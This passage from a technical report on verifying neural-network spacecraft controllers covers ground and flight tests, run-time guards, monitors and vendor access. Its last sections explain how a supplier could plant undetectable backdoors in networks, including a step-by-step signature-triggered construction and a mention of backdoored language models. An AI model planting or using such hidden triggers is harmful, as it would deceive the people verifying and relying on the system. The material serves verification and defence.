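In emulation, a physical model of the satellite moves on an air bearing, a thin film of air that lets it turn almost without friction. But if InnoCube's centre of mass were a tenth of a millimetre to one side of the pivot, gravity would exert a torque of about 0.004 newton-metres, twice the maximum torque of one of its reaction wheels. The test would then mainly measure how well the satellite was balanced.

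Robot arms can carry a mock-up along a computer-calculated path, often at a reduced scale. If 1 m in the laboratory represents 1,000 m in space, a 1 cm error in the arm's position puts the simulated spacecraft 10 m out of place. Hobbs and colleagues consider this error useful because it shows whether the controller can cope with noise. Arms are also good for testing cameras. For docking tests, engineers can use smooth granite slabs or water tanks, where two mock-ups can touch.

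### A network that chose where to point

The most detailed public account of this sequence concerns a 6U CubeSat, a satellite about the size of a shoebox. It had to keep a sensor pointed in a given direction while staying at least 45° away from the Sun. A neural network chose each waypoint, the attitude to turn to next, and the satellite's conventional attitude control system carried out the turn. The network's task was therefore less delicate than that of InnoCube's network, which commands the wheels directly.

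The developers trained the network on a textbook model. The team then used combinatorial and adaptive stress tests to search for the network's failures in the same model, and later tested it in Basilisk on a model of the actual satellite. Before the flight, the team ran thousands of simple simulations, ten processor tests and eight hardware tests. They skipped emulation, mainly because the network did not use a camera or other sensors of its own.

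The ten processor tests exposed an error in the calculation of the waypoint commands and showed that the network was sending new waypoints before the satellite had settled from the previous turn. The team corrected the calculation and reduced the command rate. The simulations had not exposed either problem, presumably because they left out some of the code and delays between the network and the wheels.

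In orbit, the network held the sensor near its target until the Sun approached, then turned the sensor away in time. About 1,250 seconds into the test, the sensor was more than 30° from the target, which broke the requirement to stay near it. Hobbs and colleagues regard this as correct behaviour because avoiding the Sun took priority. If the Sun is less than 15° from the target, no controller can meet both requirements, so the customer needs to tell the checker in advance which one takes priority.

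The attitudes in the ground tests and in flight typically differed by less than 5°, and the differences were largest while the satellite was settling after big turns. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that ground tests can accurately predict behaviour in orbit, but they reran the tests after the flight using its actual starting conditions, so "predict" is too strong. Rerunning the tests was sensible, because nobody can know a satellite's exact attitude and spin weeks ahead, and it is a fair check of the simulators. A test of prediction would also require the team to freeze the simulators and publish the expected limits before the flight.

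Even a 5° difference between the ground test and flight matters near a safety limit. If the sensor comes within 47° of the Sun in a ground test, it could break the 45° limit in flight. A checker who accepts the 5° figure should require the sensor to stay at least 50° from the Sun in ground tests, and farther during large turns.

### How separate the testers were

An announcement by the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL, 2026) almost certainly describes the same flight. One of the laboratory's own teams trained the network, which steered the satellite within a single orbit. A monitor and a set of safety limits ran alongside it in "shadow mode", recording what they would have done but not intervening.

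Eighteen of the test report's 22 authors work for the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit organisation that advises the US government on space. The tests had some technical independence because the testing team was separate from the developers and used a different simulator from the one used to train the network.

In other respects the groups overlapped. Four of the report's authors had also co-written the conference paper that describes the controller. One of them, Hobbs, had previously directed the AFRL programme from which the controller developed. Testers passed their findings directly to the developers, who supplied new versions for further tests. This is a good way to improve a controller, but it meant the testers were helping to build what they were judging. Hobbs and colleagues recommend criteria for moving between stages but publish none for this case, and they do not say who paid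 for the tests. The work is better described as thorough joint testing than as independent verification.

### InnoCube's manoeuvres

The first test on InnoCube was less cautious in one respect, because the team used a network trained for somewhat different conditions. Engineers had discovered before launch that the wheels were unreliable at low speeds, and the network had then learned to use them together with magnetic coils. The test used only the part of the network that controls the wheels, and the satellite's software limited their speed and torque to well below the levels used in training.

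On 30 October 2025, operators ran the network live as the satellite passed over the ground station. The network brought the pointing error below 1° on every axis in 114 seconds and held it there for the remaining 276 seconds of the recording. In December, Djebko and colleagues flew the retrained network, which had learned to turn more slowly. By then the satellite could run a list of commands unattended, so one 15-minute experiment could include six or seven turns.

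The next table shows how long the satellite took to settle. It counts as settled when the error on all three axes stays below 1° for at least 15 seconds.

| Set of turns | Network in orbit, average | Network in simulation, average | Conventional controller in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven turns, six of them identical | 66 s | 34 s | Settled in 3 of 7 |
| Six different turns | 87 s | about 50 s | Settled in 2 of 6 |

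The network settled in every turn, but the conventional controller did so only when the team relaxed the limit to 2°. This does not show that neural networks are better at the job. Even the most demanding of InnoCube's original tasks needed an accuracy of only 17°, so its engineers had not tried to make the conventional controller precise, and nobody retuned it after launch. Djebko and colleagues present that controller's results only as background.

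The errors below 1° were measured against the satellite's own estimate of its attitude. InnoCube has no star tracker, so during these tests it calculated its attitude by adding up the rotation rates from its gyroscopes. A constant gyroscope error of 0.02° per second, which is typical of the errors simulated in training for one of the axes, would add up to 2.4° of drift in two minutes, and this drift would not appear in the satellite's own data. The results therefore show that the network can steer to the attitude it is given, but not that the satellite's true pointing error was below 1°.

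A separate monitor could have switched the network off, but it was never triggered. The team has published the flight data, so outsiders can recalculate the settling times, although they can't repeat the flights. The team wants to run longer experiments that include the magnetic coils and to try the method on other satellites.

### The gap between simulation and reality

Once it had settled, InnoCube's network was about as accurate in orbit as in simulation, but it took nearly twice as long to settle. The CubeSat's ground tests also matched its flight least well while it was settling. This is probably because, near the target, the network measures and corrects the remaining error every second, so a somewhat wrong model does little harm. During a large turn, the result depends more on how quickly and strongly the wheels respond.

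For pointing, this usually only causes a delay, but docking leaves less room for error. The spacecraft described earlier, drifting at 0.4 m/s, needs almost a metre to stop under full braking, and almost 1.8 m if its thrusters respond two seconds late. A neural controller that had pointed dozens of satellites correctly could still fail at docking, so success at pointing is weak evidence that it can dock.

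Trainers try to prepare the network for the gap between simulation and reality by varying the simulated satellite, a method called domain randomisation. The network then has to learn a strategy that works for all the variations. InnoCube's trainers varied the satellite's resistance to turning, its initial spin and the accuracy of its magnetic compensation, among other things. The method helps only with the kinds of difference that trainers include, and InnoCube's trainers did not include the wheels' delays.

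After a failure, engineers usually correct the simulator and retrain the network. Djebko and colleagues deliberately left their simulator unchanged to show that the network could handle unexpected conditions. This made sense for a demonstration, but a verifier should add the measured delays to the simulator, then repeat the manoeuvres many times with delays of different lengths that occur at the worst moments.

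### VIVAS

Somebody still has to choose which moments to simulate. ESA funded a method for this called VIVAS (Verification and Validation of Autonomous Systems), which ran from May 2022 to June 2023. The companies Solenix and Trasys developed it with Fondazione Bruno Kessler (FBK), an Italian research institute. Solenix's *VIVAS Executive Summary Report* (2023) describes four steps. For the CubeSat's network, they could work like this:

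1. An engineer writes a coarse model of the satellite with a few conditions, such as "the Sun is near the target" and "the satellite is turning". A model checker, a program that searches through the possible sequences of conditions, tries to prove that these two never occur together. It fails and produces a sequence in which they do.
2. A second program turns this sequence into a scenario with actual numbers for the orbit, attitude and spin.
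3. A detailed simulator runs the scenario with the network in the loop.
4. A monitor checks whether the sensor stayed 45° from the Sun, and by what margin. It also checks that the simulated flight followed the intended sequence, since otherwise the test would not count towards coverage.

The project tested the method on a simulated Mars rover that had to approach a drilling site and collect a sample. In one test case, a learned model estimated how long activities would take and what resources they would use. A wrong estimate could disrupt the rover's later plans, and testing the model on its own would not reveal this. In the other case, an image network scanned for unusual objects while the rover drove.

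VIVAS suits an outside verifier, who can write the coarse model from the customer's requirements without using the vendor's tests. But the model checker can combine only the conditions written into that model, so an engineer who did not know about the delays in InnoCube's wheels would never get a scenario that included them. Solenix concludes that the method is feasible, but gives no count of faults found and no comparison with random tests, so its advantage over simpler methods remains unproven.

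Solenix recommended trying the method in other settings, and at least two later projects have done so, though neither tested a spacecraft controller. ESA's *Verifiable AI/ML techniques for PNT applications* describes VAIPOSA, which applied the method to learned navigation in a simulated road environment. According to FBK, VAIPOSA was due to end in March 2026. *System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems with the VIVAS framework*, by Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta, describes using the method on self-driving software in a driving simulator.

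### What a few flights can show

The flights showed that a network trained in simulation can steer a real satellite, which some engineers had reason to doubt before October 2025. They provide much less evidence of how often such networks fail. Djebko and colleagues describe sixteen turns in detail, all successful. Even if these were independent tests, the failure rate could be as high as 17%. They were not independent, because all sixteen took place on one satellite, and fifteen used the same network within ten days.

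Other flights add little to the count. The CubeSat test and the Moon tracker may have used the same satellite, since both flew on a 6U CubeSat and three engineers worked on both. GovCIO Media's *NRL demonstrates first reinforcement learning robot control in space* reports that in May 2025 the US Naval Research Laboratory used reinforcement learning to control Astrobee, a free-flying robot inside the International Space Station. The team prepared the test in three months. Astrobee offers real weightlessness with astronauts close by, but no vacuum and no orbital manoeuvres. SatNews' *Shield AI and Sedaro Validate On-Orbit AI Pilot and Edge Autonomy* (2026) announces a further test on a satellite in August 2026. "AI pilot" can mean either planning software or a neural controller, and the announcement alone does not establish which will be tested.

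Flights are good at revealing mistakes in the ground tests. The Moon tracker's runs exposed old images and a wrong gain, and InnoCube's exposed delays in the reaction wheels. A verifier can learn more from one new kind of fault than from ten more successes. Teams are more likely to publish successes than failures, so Lupu and colleagues' account of their failed runs is especially useful.

More flights are still hard to get because of the trust gap that Hobbs and colleagues describe. The earlier HOPAS project planned to let a network adjust a conventional controller's commands on ESA's OPS-SAT, but tested the full closed loop only in simulation and on the ground. One cautious option is to run the network in orbit while the conventional controller keeps control. This tests the network's timing and its response to real sensor data, but the test has the same weakness as a replay because the network's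 commands have no effect.

InnoCube avoided this circular problem because a failed experiment would have done little harm. Any owner can look for similar conditions, for example near the end of a satellite's mission. But if operators allow tests only where failure does little harm, the evidence will come mostly from easy cases. As an intermediate step, a docking controller could first fly the spacecraft to an empty point in space. This would test the thrusters and braking without endangering another spacecraft, but the camera would have no target and there would be no physical contact.

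## Limits and monitors that act during flight

A few successful flights cannot show that a neural controller rarely fails, and proofs so far cover only small networks. Run-time assurance avoids both problems by limiting the damage a failure can do. A simpler program, the guard, checks each command from the network before it reaches the wheels or thrusters, and changes or replaces any that would be unsafe. If a verifier can prove that the guard keeps the spacecraft safe whatever commands the network sends, then thousands of weights that nobody can interpret no longer determine whether the spacecraft is safe.

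The method works with any controller. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* describes a laboratory test at the Georgia Institute of Technology in which the unverified controller was a person with a joystick. The guard kept a laser, standing in for a satellite's sensor, out of a forbidden cone. Satellites already carry a crude guard called safe mode. After a fault, it turns the solar panels towards the Sun and tries to contact the ground. This protects the satellite but interrupts its work, so engineers look for guards that intervene less.

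### The safety cage

ECSS calls its version a safety cage, which is a set of rules. Each rule protects a condition that still leaves time to prevent a disaster, such as a component being hotter than recommended but not yet hot enough to fail. If the condition is about to be violated, the cage either blocks a change, such as a thruster firing, or forces one, such as switching off a heater. The rules must be loose enough for the network to do its job but strict enough to stop dangerous commands.

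The handbook illustrates this with a lunar lander whose network estimates the height above the surface and so determines when the engine brakes. Braking too late destroys the lander, while braking too early wastes fuel but may be recoverable, so the cage mainly has to prevent late braking. A conventional program also estimates the height, but less precisely. If the two estimates disagree, the cage checks whether the current measurements resemble the network's training data and chooses which estimate to use. It can also give the conventional estimate more weight as the lander nears the ground.

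ECSS advises designers not to "mitigate ML with more ML", because a second network could fail for the same reasons as the first. For category B, it suggests running the cage and the network on hardware that shares as little power, memory and data wiring as possible. It also warns that a backup can pass through unsafe states on its way to a safe one. For example, a satellite taking the shortest route back to a safe attitude might sweep its camera across the Sun.

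ECSS expects better verification methods to make in-flight limits and monitors unnecessary one day. That still seems far off for networks that process camera images.

### Switching to a backup

The simplest guard lets the network's commands through until the next one would put the spacecraft in a state where a backup controller could no longer keep it safe. It then hands control to the backup. InnoCube's monitor switched when the turning rate exceeded a fixed limit. A guard can also simulate the backup's response before accepting each command.

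Suppose the docking spacecraft from the earlier examples approaches at 0.4 m/s and needs 0.96 m to stop. At 1.5 m from the target, the network commands it to coast for another second. Coasting would leave 1.1 m, which is enough, so the guard allows the command. One second later, the same command would leave only 0.7 m, so the guard brakes immediately.

Some backups only prevent harm, for example by retreating from the target. Others can finish the mission with a conventional controller. Both kinds are easier to verify than a network, but switching to a backup discards the network's whole command even if only a small part is unsafe. According to Hobbs and colleagues, switching guards also generally handle only one or a few limits at a time.

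### A filter in one dimension

A filter changes the command as little as possible. The docking speed limit shows how one works. Let r be the distance to the target in metres, s the closing speed in metres per second, and u the closing acceleration. The barrier function

h = 0.2 + 0.002r − s

is the margin below the speed limit, so the spacecraft obeys the limit as long as h is not negative. The filter requires

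dh/dt + 0.1h ≥ 0.

This allows the margin to shrink by at most a tenth of its current value per second, so it can approach zero but never fall below it.

The distance shrinks at the rate s and the speed grows at the rate u, so dh/dt = −0.002s − u. Substituting this into the requirement gives

u ≤ 0.1h − 0.002s.

At 100 m and 0.39 m/s, h is 0.01, and u can be at most 0.001 − 0.00078 = 0.00022 m/s². If the network commands 0.01, the filter reduces it to 0.00022. Without the filter, the spacecraft would break the speed limit within a second. This is what happens to the same command at other speeds, all at 100 m:

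| Closing speed, m/s | Margin h | Largest allowed u, m/s² | Effect on a command of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.0196 | Passes unchanged |
| 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.0043 | Reduced |
| 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.00022 | Reduced almost to zero |
| 0.40 | 0 | −0.0008 | Replaced by gentle braking |
| 0.41 | −0.01 | −0.0018 | Replaced by stronger braking |

The last row shows that the filter also corrects a spacecraft that is already too fast.

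A verifier has to confirm that the thrusters can brake as hard as the filter may require. At the speed limit of 0.4 m/s, the required deceleration is 0.0008 m/s², about a hundredth of the 0.083 m/s² available. The filter's condition resembles the certificates that researchers prove before flight, but the filter enforces it by changing the command, so nobody has to analyse the network.

The constant 0.1 determines how early the filter intervenes. With a constant of 1, the filter would allow 0.0092 m/s² in the example, almost the full command. If the spacecraft then held this acceleration for a second, it would very slightly exceed the limit. The inequality guarantees safety only if it holds continuously, but a flight computer sends commands at intervals. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Reorientation with Pointing Keep-Out Constraint* (2026) uses a stricter inner limit to cover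 the time between commands. At each step, its filter finds the torque closest to the network's output that keeps the satellite out of a forbidden direction and within the limits of its actuators.

The acceleration u also includes the effect of orbital motion. At 100 m directly above the target, this effect can reach 0.0003 m/s², which is more than the filter allowed at a speed of 0.39 m/s. A guard that ignored this effect would calculate the wrong thrust.

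### Fourteen constraints at once

STARS (Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space), a three-year programme of the US Air Force Research Laboratory, designed a guard to enforce 14 constraints together on spacecraft that inspect another spacecraft. The constraints include the distance-dependent speed limit, a minimum separation, a direction to avoid so that the Sun does not blind a sensor, and limits on temperature and battery charge. The inspecting spacecraft must also stay on a path that would not cause a collision even if its thrusters failed. The programme's account lists only 11 kinds of constraint, possibly because some apply separately to each axis.

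The filter looks for the command closest to the network's that satisfies every constraint written as a barrier function. A switching guard handles the other constraints, such as the limit on total fuel. The team tested the controller and filter with drones that imitated spacecraft, and reported that the drones stayed on task and within the constraints despite real disturbances.

When constraints are combined, there may be no command that satisfies them all. For example, the solar panels may need to face the Sun while the camera has to avoid it and the antenna has to point at the ground. In the STARS prototype, operators can rank the constraints, change their values or switch them off. This is useful in an emergency, but every new setting creates a slightly different guard, so a verifier should check the whole range of settings operators may choose.

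*Control Barrier Functions for Safe Free-Flying Robotic Spacecraft Operations* (Meinert, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) uses separate filters to limit the position, attitude and robot arm of a spacecraft that grasps a tumbling target. Each filter takes the safe commands from earlier filters as known inputs. The limits come from ESA's guidelines for close approaches and include a cone-shaped approach corridor. The tests ran only in the Basilisk simulator.

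Barrier functions have been used on real aircraft, including the VISTA F-16 jet (*Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, 2026). The guard on the 2026 CubeSat ran in shadow mode, and Hobbs and colleagues left its results to a later paper.

### Timing on space processors

A filter has to solve a small optimisation problem before every command. Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance*, measured how long this takes for the STARS inspection task. The network had two inner layers of 256 neurons. These are the times for the network and filter together, in milliseconds:

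| Filter and processor | Typical time | Longest observed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed formulas, radiation-tolerant board | 0.15 | 2.0 |
| Fixed formulas, two commercial boards | 2.4 to 4.6 | 15 |
| Simulated backup in one-second steps, radiation-tolerant board | 5.2 to 5.6 | 9.8 |
| Discrete-time formulas, radiation-tolerant board | 3.7 to 12.8 | 60,000 |

The commercial boards ran Python and the radiation-tolerant board ran C++, so the difference between them is weak evidence of how the chips compare. The discrete-time filter needed a more general solver, which sometimes failed to finish before the team's 60-second cut-off. In that time, a spacecraft drifting at 0.4 m/s would travel 24 m.

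Dunlap and colleagues estimate that the task needs no more than ten commands a second, which allows 100 ms for each. They conclude that every filter except the discrete-time one was fast enough. But on a third commercial board, the fixed-formula filter once took 148 ms even without the network. The measurements do not support the later STARS account's claim that the longest times were "well below 2 milliseconds" on both types of processor.

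Even the good results do not guarantee that the filter will always finish on time. The radiation-tolerant board ran 10,000 cases for each set-up. By the 3/n rule, 10,000 cases without an overrun are still consistent with overruns in up to 0.03% of commands, which at ten commands a second could mean one every five or six minutes. A verifier therefore needs a calculated upper limit on the running time and a rule for what the spacecraft does if the filter is late.

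### Networks that come to depend on the guard

Developers can also use a guard to keep the network in safe states during training, but the network can then learn to rely on the guard. If the guard always brakes in time, for example, the network may receive the same reward whether or not it learns to brake.

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 controllers on a pendulum and two docking tasks, then tested them with the guard on and off. During training, some controllers lost a small amount of reward each time the guard intervened. The next table gives average success rates for one training algorithm and a switching guard. Success meant coming within 20 m of the target at less than 0.2 m/s.

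| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success with guard | Success without guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docking in a plane | no | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in a plane | yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | no | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | yes | 89% | 92% |

The results are more mixed than the STARS account of this work suggests, which is that networks become dependent on the guard unless the reward encourages them to behave safely themselves. The penalty worked well in three dimensions, but in two dimensions success still fell from 73% to 46% without the guard. Networks trained in the same way also differed depending on their random starting point, and the pendulum controllers did not become dependent at all. Hamilton and colleagues did not test larger penalties. Overall, they had the best results when they trained without a guard and penalised violations of the limits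 directly.

A network's dependence on the guard can be harmful even if the guard is always on, because operators may switch off a constraint or the guard may receive wrong measurements. The owner may believe the spacecraft has two layers of protection when the network has never learned to provide the first. A checker should therefore test the network in simulation both with and without the guard, and count how often the guard intervenes.

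### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs and coming failures

A guard evaluates commands by their effect on the spacecraft, while other monitors check for signs that the network itself is unreliable. The simplest records the range of each input during training and raises an alarm if a value in flight falls outside it. This catches a rotation rate twice as high as any in training, but it can miss an unfamiliar combination of values that are each within range. Some monitors therefore also check the network's internal values.

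BetterNet, which Hobbs and colleagues used for the CubeSat's controller, is a statistical model that links the network's internal values to its performance. They fitted it to simulations to estimate the probability that the satellite would both point at its target and avoid the Sun. It also gives an outlier score, which rises when these values differ from those in the simulations.

The team then applied BetterNet to data from the flight. Its prediction began to fall at about 900 seconds, and the satellite stopped meeting the pointing requirement at about 1,250 seconds. Almost six minutes' warning would give an operator time to respond. The outlier score stayed low, which was reasonable because the simulations had included similar situations. A check for unfamiliar inputs alone would therefore have missed this failure.

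But this was an easy case, because the satellite was turning away from the Sun as intended. From a satellite in low orbit, the Sun appears to move about 22° in 350 seconds relative to a target direction that turns with the orbit. A short formula could have predicted the conflict from the Sun's position. A harder test would involve a failure that no simple formula predicts, such as a slow reaction wheel. One event is also too few to estimate how often BetterNet raises false alarms.

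A monitor is unusable if it raises too many false alarms. AIVIONIC's monitor rejected 7 of 20 normal images. Even with a false alarm rate of 1% per check, a docking with 60 independent checks would have a 45% chance of at least one false alarm. If every alarm stopped the approach, the spacecraft would often fail to dock when nothing was wrong. Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce these unnecessary stops but delay the response to a real failure.

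AIKO's *SAFEXPLAIN* describes a European project that added diagnostics, redundancy and supervision to a network for camera-based navigation. In a simulated approach to a satellite, the system detected every fault the team introduced, including noise, delayed images and changes to the network. AIKO, which led this part of the project, gives no rate of false alarms or missed faults. The team also chose the faults itself, so the demonstration is weak evidence that the system would detect faults nobody expected.

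A monitor fitted to data is itself a learned component, so ECSS's advice against using one learned component to protect another applies to it. Such a monitor can reasonably warn an operator or make the spacecraft slow down early, but the last protection against a collision should be a limit that a verifier can check in full.

### What the guard cannot supply

A guard needs a safe state into which it can put the spacecraft. For this, STARS used closed elliptical paths around the target, on which a spacecraft can wait without using fuel or colliding. This works at a distance, but a robot arm that has half grasped a tumbling satellite may have no such state, because holding on and letting go could both cause damage.

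Limited thrust also shrinks the set of states from which a guard can ensure safety. *SafeSpace* (Ong, van Wijk and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for this reason, the regions engineers can certify are often much more conservative than necessary. Its method joins several certified regions into a larger one, which gives the network more freedom. The paper demonstrates the method on attitude control and on holding a position in orbit.

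Engineers must also be able to write down the guard's limits. They can do this for speed, but not for what counts as a correct outline of the Moon. For an image task like that, a guard can limit what the spacecraft does with the network's answer but cannot check the answer itself.

A guard also does not ensure that the spacecraft completes its mission. In Hamilton and colleagues' three-dimensional task, networks trained without the penalty succeeded in only half their attempts, even with the guard on. A customer who accepts a guard as a substitute for testing the network may therefore receive a spacecraft that is safe but often fails at its task.

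### When the network supplies the measurements

The objection is most serious for camera-based navigation. The filter in the example treats r and s as known. Suppose the spacecraft is approaching at 0.41 m/s but the navigation system reports 0.39 m/s. The filter calculates a margin of 0.01 when the true margin is −0.01, so it allows the spacecraft to accelerate slightly when it is already moving too fast.

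If the largest possible errors are known, the guard can allow for them. With errors of up to 2.2 m in distance and 0.02 m/s in speed, it would reduce the calculated margin by 0.0044 + 0.02 = 0.0244 m/s and keep the spacecraft below about 0.376 m/s at 100 m. A full guarantee must also account for how the errors develop while the backup is in control. Van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues (2026) provide a method for this in *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions*. They note that most work on barrier functions assumes the state is known perfectly. Their guarantee requires a known limit on the estimation error and a backup controller that engineers have already verified.

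*Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026), a study of drones, cites a similar extension to learned perception, also with a limit on the errors. Usually nobody can provide such a limit for a camera network. A guard that allowed only for the median error of Stanford's method would leave too little margin half the time, and one that allowed for every conceivable error might never let the spacecraft approach.

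ECSS describes a partial solution for an orbital rendezvous. A Kalman filter predicts an interval for the next distance, and the spacecraft raises an alarm if the network's estimate falls outside it. This would catch a sudden jump from 10 m to 30 m. But if the filter also uses the network's estimates, a slowly growing error could shift the interval too and might never trigger the alarm.

A separate sensor is more reliable, even if it is less precise. A laser rangefinder with an error of half a metre might be too coarse for final docking but good enough for a guard that stops the approach several metres away. ECSS suggests that temperature sensors could show roughly which side of a spacecraft faces the Sun, to check a network that sets the angle of the solar panels.

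### Who should build the guard

DART, a NASA spacecraft launched on 15 April 2005, shows the danger of shared assumptions, though it did not use a neural network. It was meant to approach the satellite MUBLCOM and manoeuvre around it without help from the ground. NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* records that ground staff noticed navigation problems during the first eight hours, which otherwise went to plan. DART later collided with MUBLCOM.

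According to SpaceWar's *Lots Of Little Errors Caused DART Spacecraft Mishap*, one of DART's navigation receivers measured velocity with an error. The preflight simulator modeled the receiver as perfect, and the same assumption passed into the flight software. The spacecraft's builder, Orbital Sciences, knew about the error but did not try to correct it. DART's collision-avoidance mechanism did not prevent the collision.

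The vendor that trains the network should therefore not build the guard. It would probably use the same simulator and thruster model for both. If InnoCube's trainers had built a guard that predicted braking with their simulator, the guard, like the network, would have been built for wheels that respond immediately. The vendor also has a commercial reason to loosen the limits, because every intervention in a demonstration suggests that its network made a mistake.

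For the same reason, a vendor that supplies camera navigation should not provide the guard's only measurement of distance. The guard's builder needs separate measurements of the spacecraft's mass, thrust and delays, and a sensor that does not depend on the camera network.

A guard also needs access to the right part of the control system, which may belong to yet another vendor. The CubeSat's network only chose the next attitude to turn to. A guard at that level can reject or change the chosen attitude, but Hobbs and colleagues point out that it has little direct control over torque or speed. To limit those, the guard's builder needs access to the conventional attitude control software, and the customer has to write that access into the contract before the vendors finalize their interfaces.

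## Organising verification so that it does not rest on the vendor

The builder of a guard needs access to other companies' software, and almost every other check depends on something a vendor owns. Proofs require the weights, repeating the training requires the code, and even a simple test requires a working copy of the network. After signing a contract, a vendor has little reason to hand over anything the contract does not list, so the customer has to work out what the verifier will need before signing.

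### Four levels of access

| Access | What the verifier receives | Checks it adds | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | A working copy that answers any input | Secret test sets, searches for failures, closed-loop simulation, timing, beam tests | Any guarantee about inputs that nobody tried |
| Weights | The network file and the scaling of its inputs | Proofs, limits on rounding error, monitors that read internal values, a separate program to run the network | Mistakes in the data or simulator behind the weights |
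| Training data and code | Data, labels, simulator, reward function, settings, random seeds | Searches for wrong labels, comparison of the simulator with the real satellite, repeat training | Networks that the vendor tried and rejected |
| Full development records | Failed runs, test logs, review minutes, change history | A count of rejected networks, a list of known faults, comparison of each company's assumptions | Anything that nobody wrote down |

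Each level includes the ones above it. Query access is much less useful if the copy of the network runs on the vendor's computers, because the vendor could record the secret test inputs or answer them with a different network. The verifier should hold the copy, ideally the flight file running on the flight chip.

How much each further level adds depends on the network. For a small controller like InnoCube's, the weights matter most because they make proofs possible. For a camera network, proofs cover only small regions around known images, so a verifier may learn more from the training data. For example, someone who checked the wildfire detector's automatic labels could have suspected that it would have trouble in cities before running any tests.

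A vendor could train 20 networks, deliver the one that passed, and hand over that network's weights, data and code without mentioning the other 19. The verifier could learn of them only from the development records, and would need enough time to search those records. Time was a problem for the outside reviewers of Ariane 5.

### Access to each part of the controller

Suppose a customer is buying the docking version of the controller, with a camera network to locate the target. This is roughly what the customer can expect to get for each part:

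| Part | Likely access | How the verifier can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Code, if it is open source like Basilisk | Compare it with measurements of the real wheels and thrusters |
| Controller training | Data and code, if the contract asks before training starts | Repeat the training |
| Controller weights | Weights | Prove limits on its commands |
| Pretrained camera network | Published weights, or queries only | Test it on new images |
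| Compiler | Queries only: a network goes in and a file comes out | Compare the network's outputs before and after |
| Processor | A chip to test, but not its design | Measure timing and run beam tests |
| Integration | Full records, because someone writes this part for the mission | Review gains, units, buffers and delays |

The pretrained network is the hardest part to verify independently. Its maker may supply only a locked file and refuse to disclose the weights, the training images or anything else. The verifier can still run the network on 3,000 independent new images and, if it makes no serious mistakes, conclude with about 95% confidence that its failure rate on such images is below 0.1%. However, the verifier cannot prove properties of the network without its weights, or check whether the test images resemble the undisclosed training images.

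The customer then has two reasonable choices. One is to treat the network as an untrusted sensor and rely on a guard with its own rangefinder. The other is to train a new network to reproduce the locked network's answers on images the customer chooses, much as the Moon tracker's team did with DINO. The customer would have the new network's weights, data and training code, so every check in the first table would become possible. But the copy will repeat many of the original's mistakes, and the maker's licence may forbid copying.

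### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Tests and data reviews look mainly for honest mistakes, but someone could also deliberately hide unwanted behaviour in a network. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change a network's output by slightly altering its input. The vendor as a company need not be responsible. In their 2024 workshop paper *Space-Domain AI Applications need Rigorous Security Risk Analysis*, Weber and Franke name compromised insiders as the most likely source of poisoned mission data. For tampering with the training algorithm, they also list professional hackers, states and competitors.

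Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a supplier can plant backdoors that no efficient test will find. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. They proved one result for verifiers who can only query the network and another for verifiers who can see everything in it.

The query-only result applies to any classifier. It uses digital signatures, which are numbers that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message but that anyone can check with a public key. In a camera network, the backdoor could work like this:

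1. The supplier adds a small component that treats most of the image as a message and the faintest digits of some pixels as its signature.
2. If the signature is invalid, as it is for practically every image, the original network gives the answer.
3. If it is valid, the added component takes over and gives whatever answer the supplier wants.

If a random image had one chance in 2¹²⁸ of carrying a valid signature, three million tests would find one with a probability of about one in 10³². A cleverer search doesn't help, because finding such an image would mean forging a signature. The proof assumes only that there are functions that are easy to calculate but hard to reverse, called one-way functions. Even a verifier who had the weights could not find an image that triggers the backdoor, but they might notice the added component, because this construction does not hide it.

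The full-access result is stronger but covers far fewer networks. The verifier receives the weights, the architecture and the training data, and still cannot tell a backdoored network from an honest one. The main example has a single inner layer whose weights gᵢ and offsets bᵢ are random numbers that training never changes. Training sets only the output weights wᵢ, and the network answers yes or no according to the sign of

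w₁cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + w₂cos(2π(g₂·x + b₂)) + …

A dishonest supplier chooses the "random" numbers so that adding a secret pattern to x shifts every angle by about half a turn, which reverses the sign of each cosine and therefore the answer. Without the pattern, distinguishing these numbers from honest ones is as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A similar result for ReLU networks with one inner layer relies on the difficulty of the planted clique problem, which is to detect a group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random graph. In both cases, the supplier runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

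### How far the theorem reaches

The full-access result does not cover InnoCube's controller, because the controller's training adjusts every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive ordinary training. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) considers networks that a supplier has obfuscated, or rewritten to hide how they work. A vendor might do this to protect its secrets, so a contract that promises "the weights" should rule out obfuscated weights.

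The full-access result is a more serious warning about camera networks than about small controllers, because the secret pattern has one entry for each input. A backdoor in a network with 39 inputs would depend on a lattice problem in 39 dimensions, which an ordinary computer can solve, whereas an image with a million pixels gives the supplier a million dimensions.

Small controllers have another advantage. The theorem rules out efficient tests, but the solvers used for proofs are not efficient in this sense, because they can take exponentially long in the worst case. If a solver proves that no input in a given range produces an excessive torque, then no trigger in that range can produce one either. The verifier learns nothing about backdoors if the solver runs out of time.

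The attacker also has to get the trigger into the network's input. Camera noise would garble a signature hidden in the least significant bits of an image, although the supplier can make the signature more resistant with error-correcting codes. Altering the image in software between the camera and the network would be easier. A verifier should therefore list every program and person able to change each input, and ask the customer to reduce their number.

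### Retraining and removal without detection

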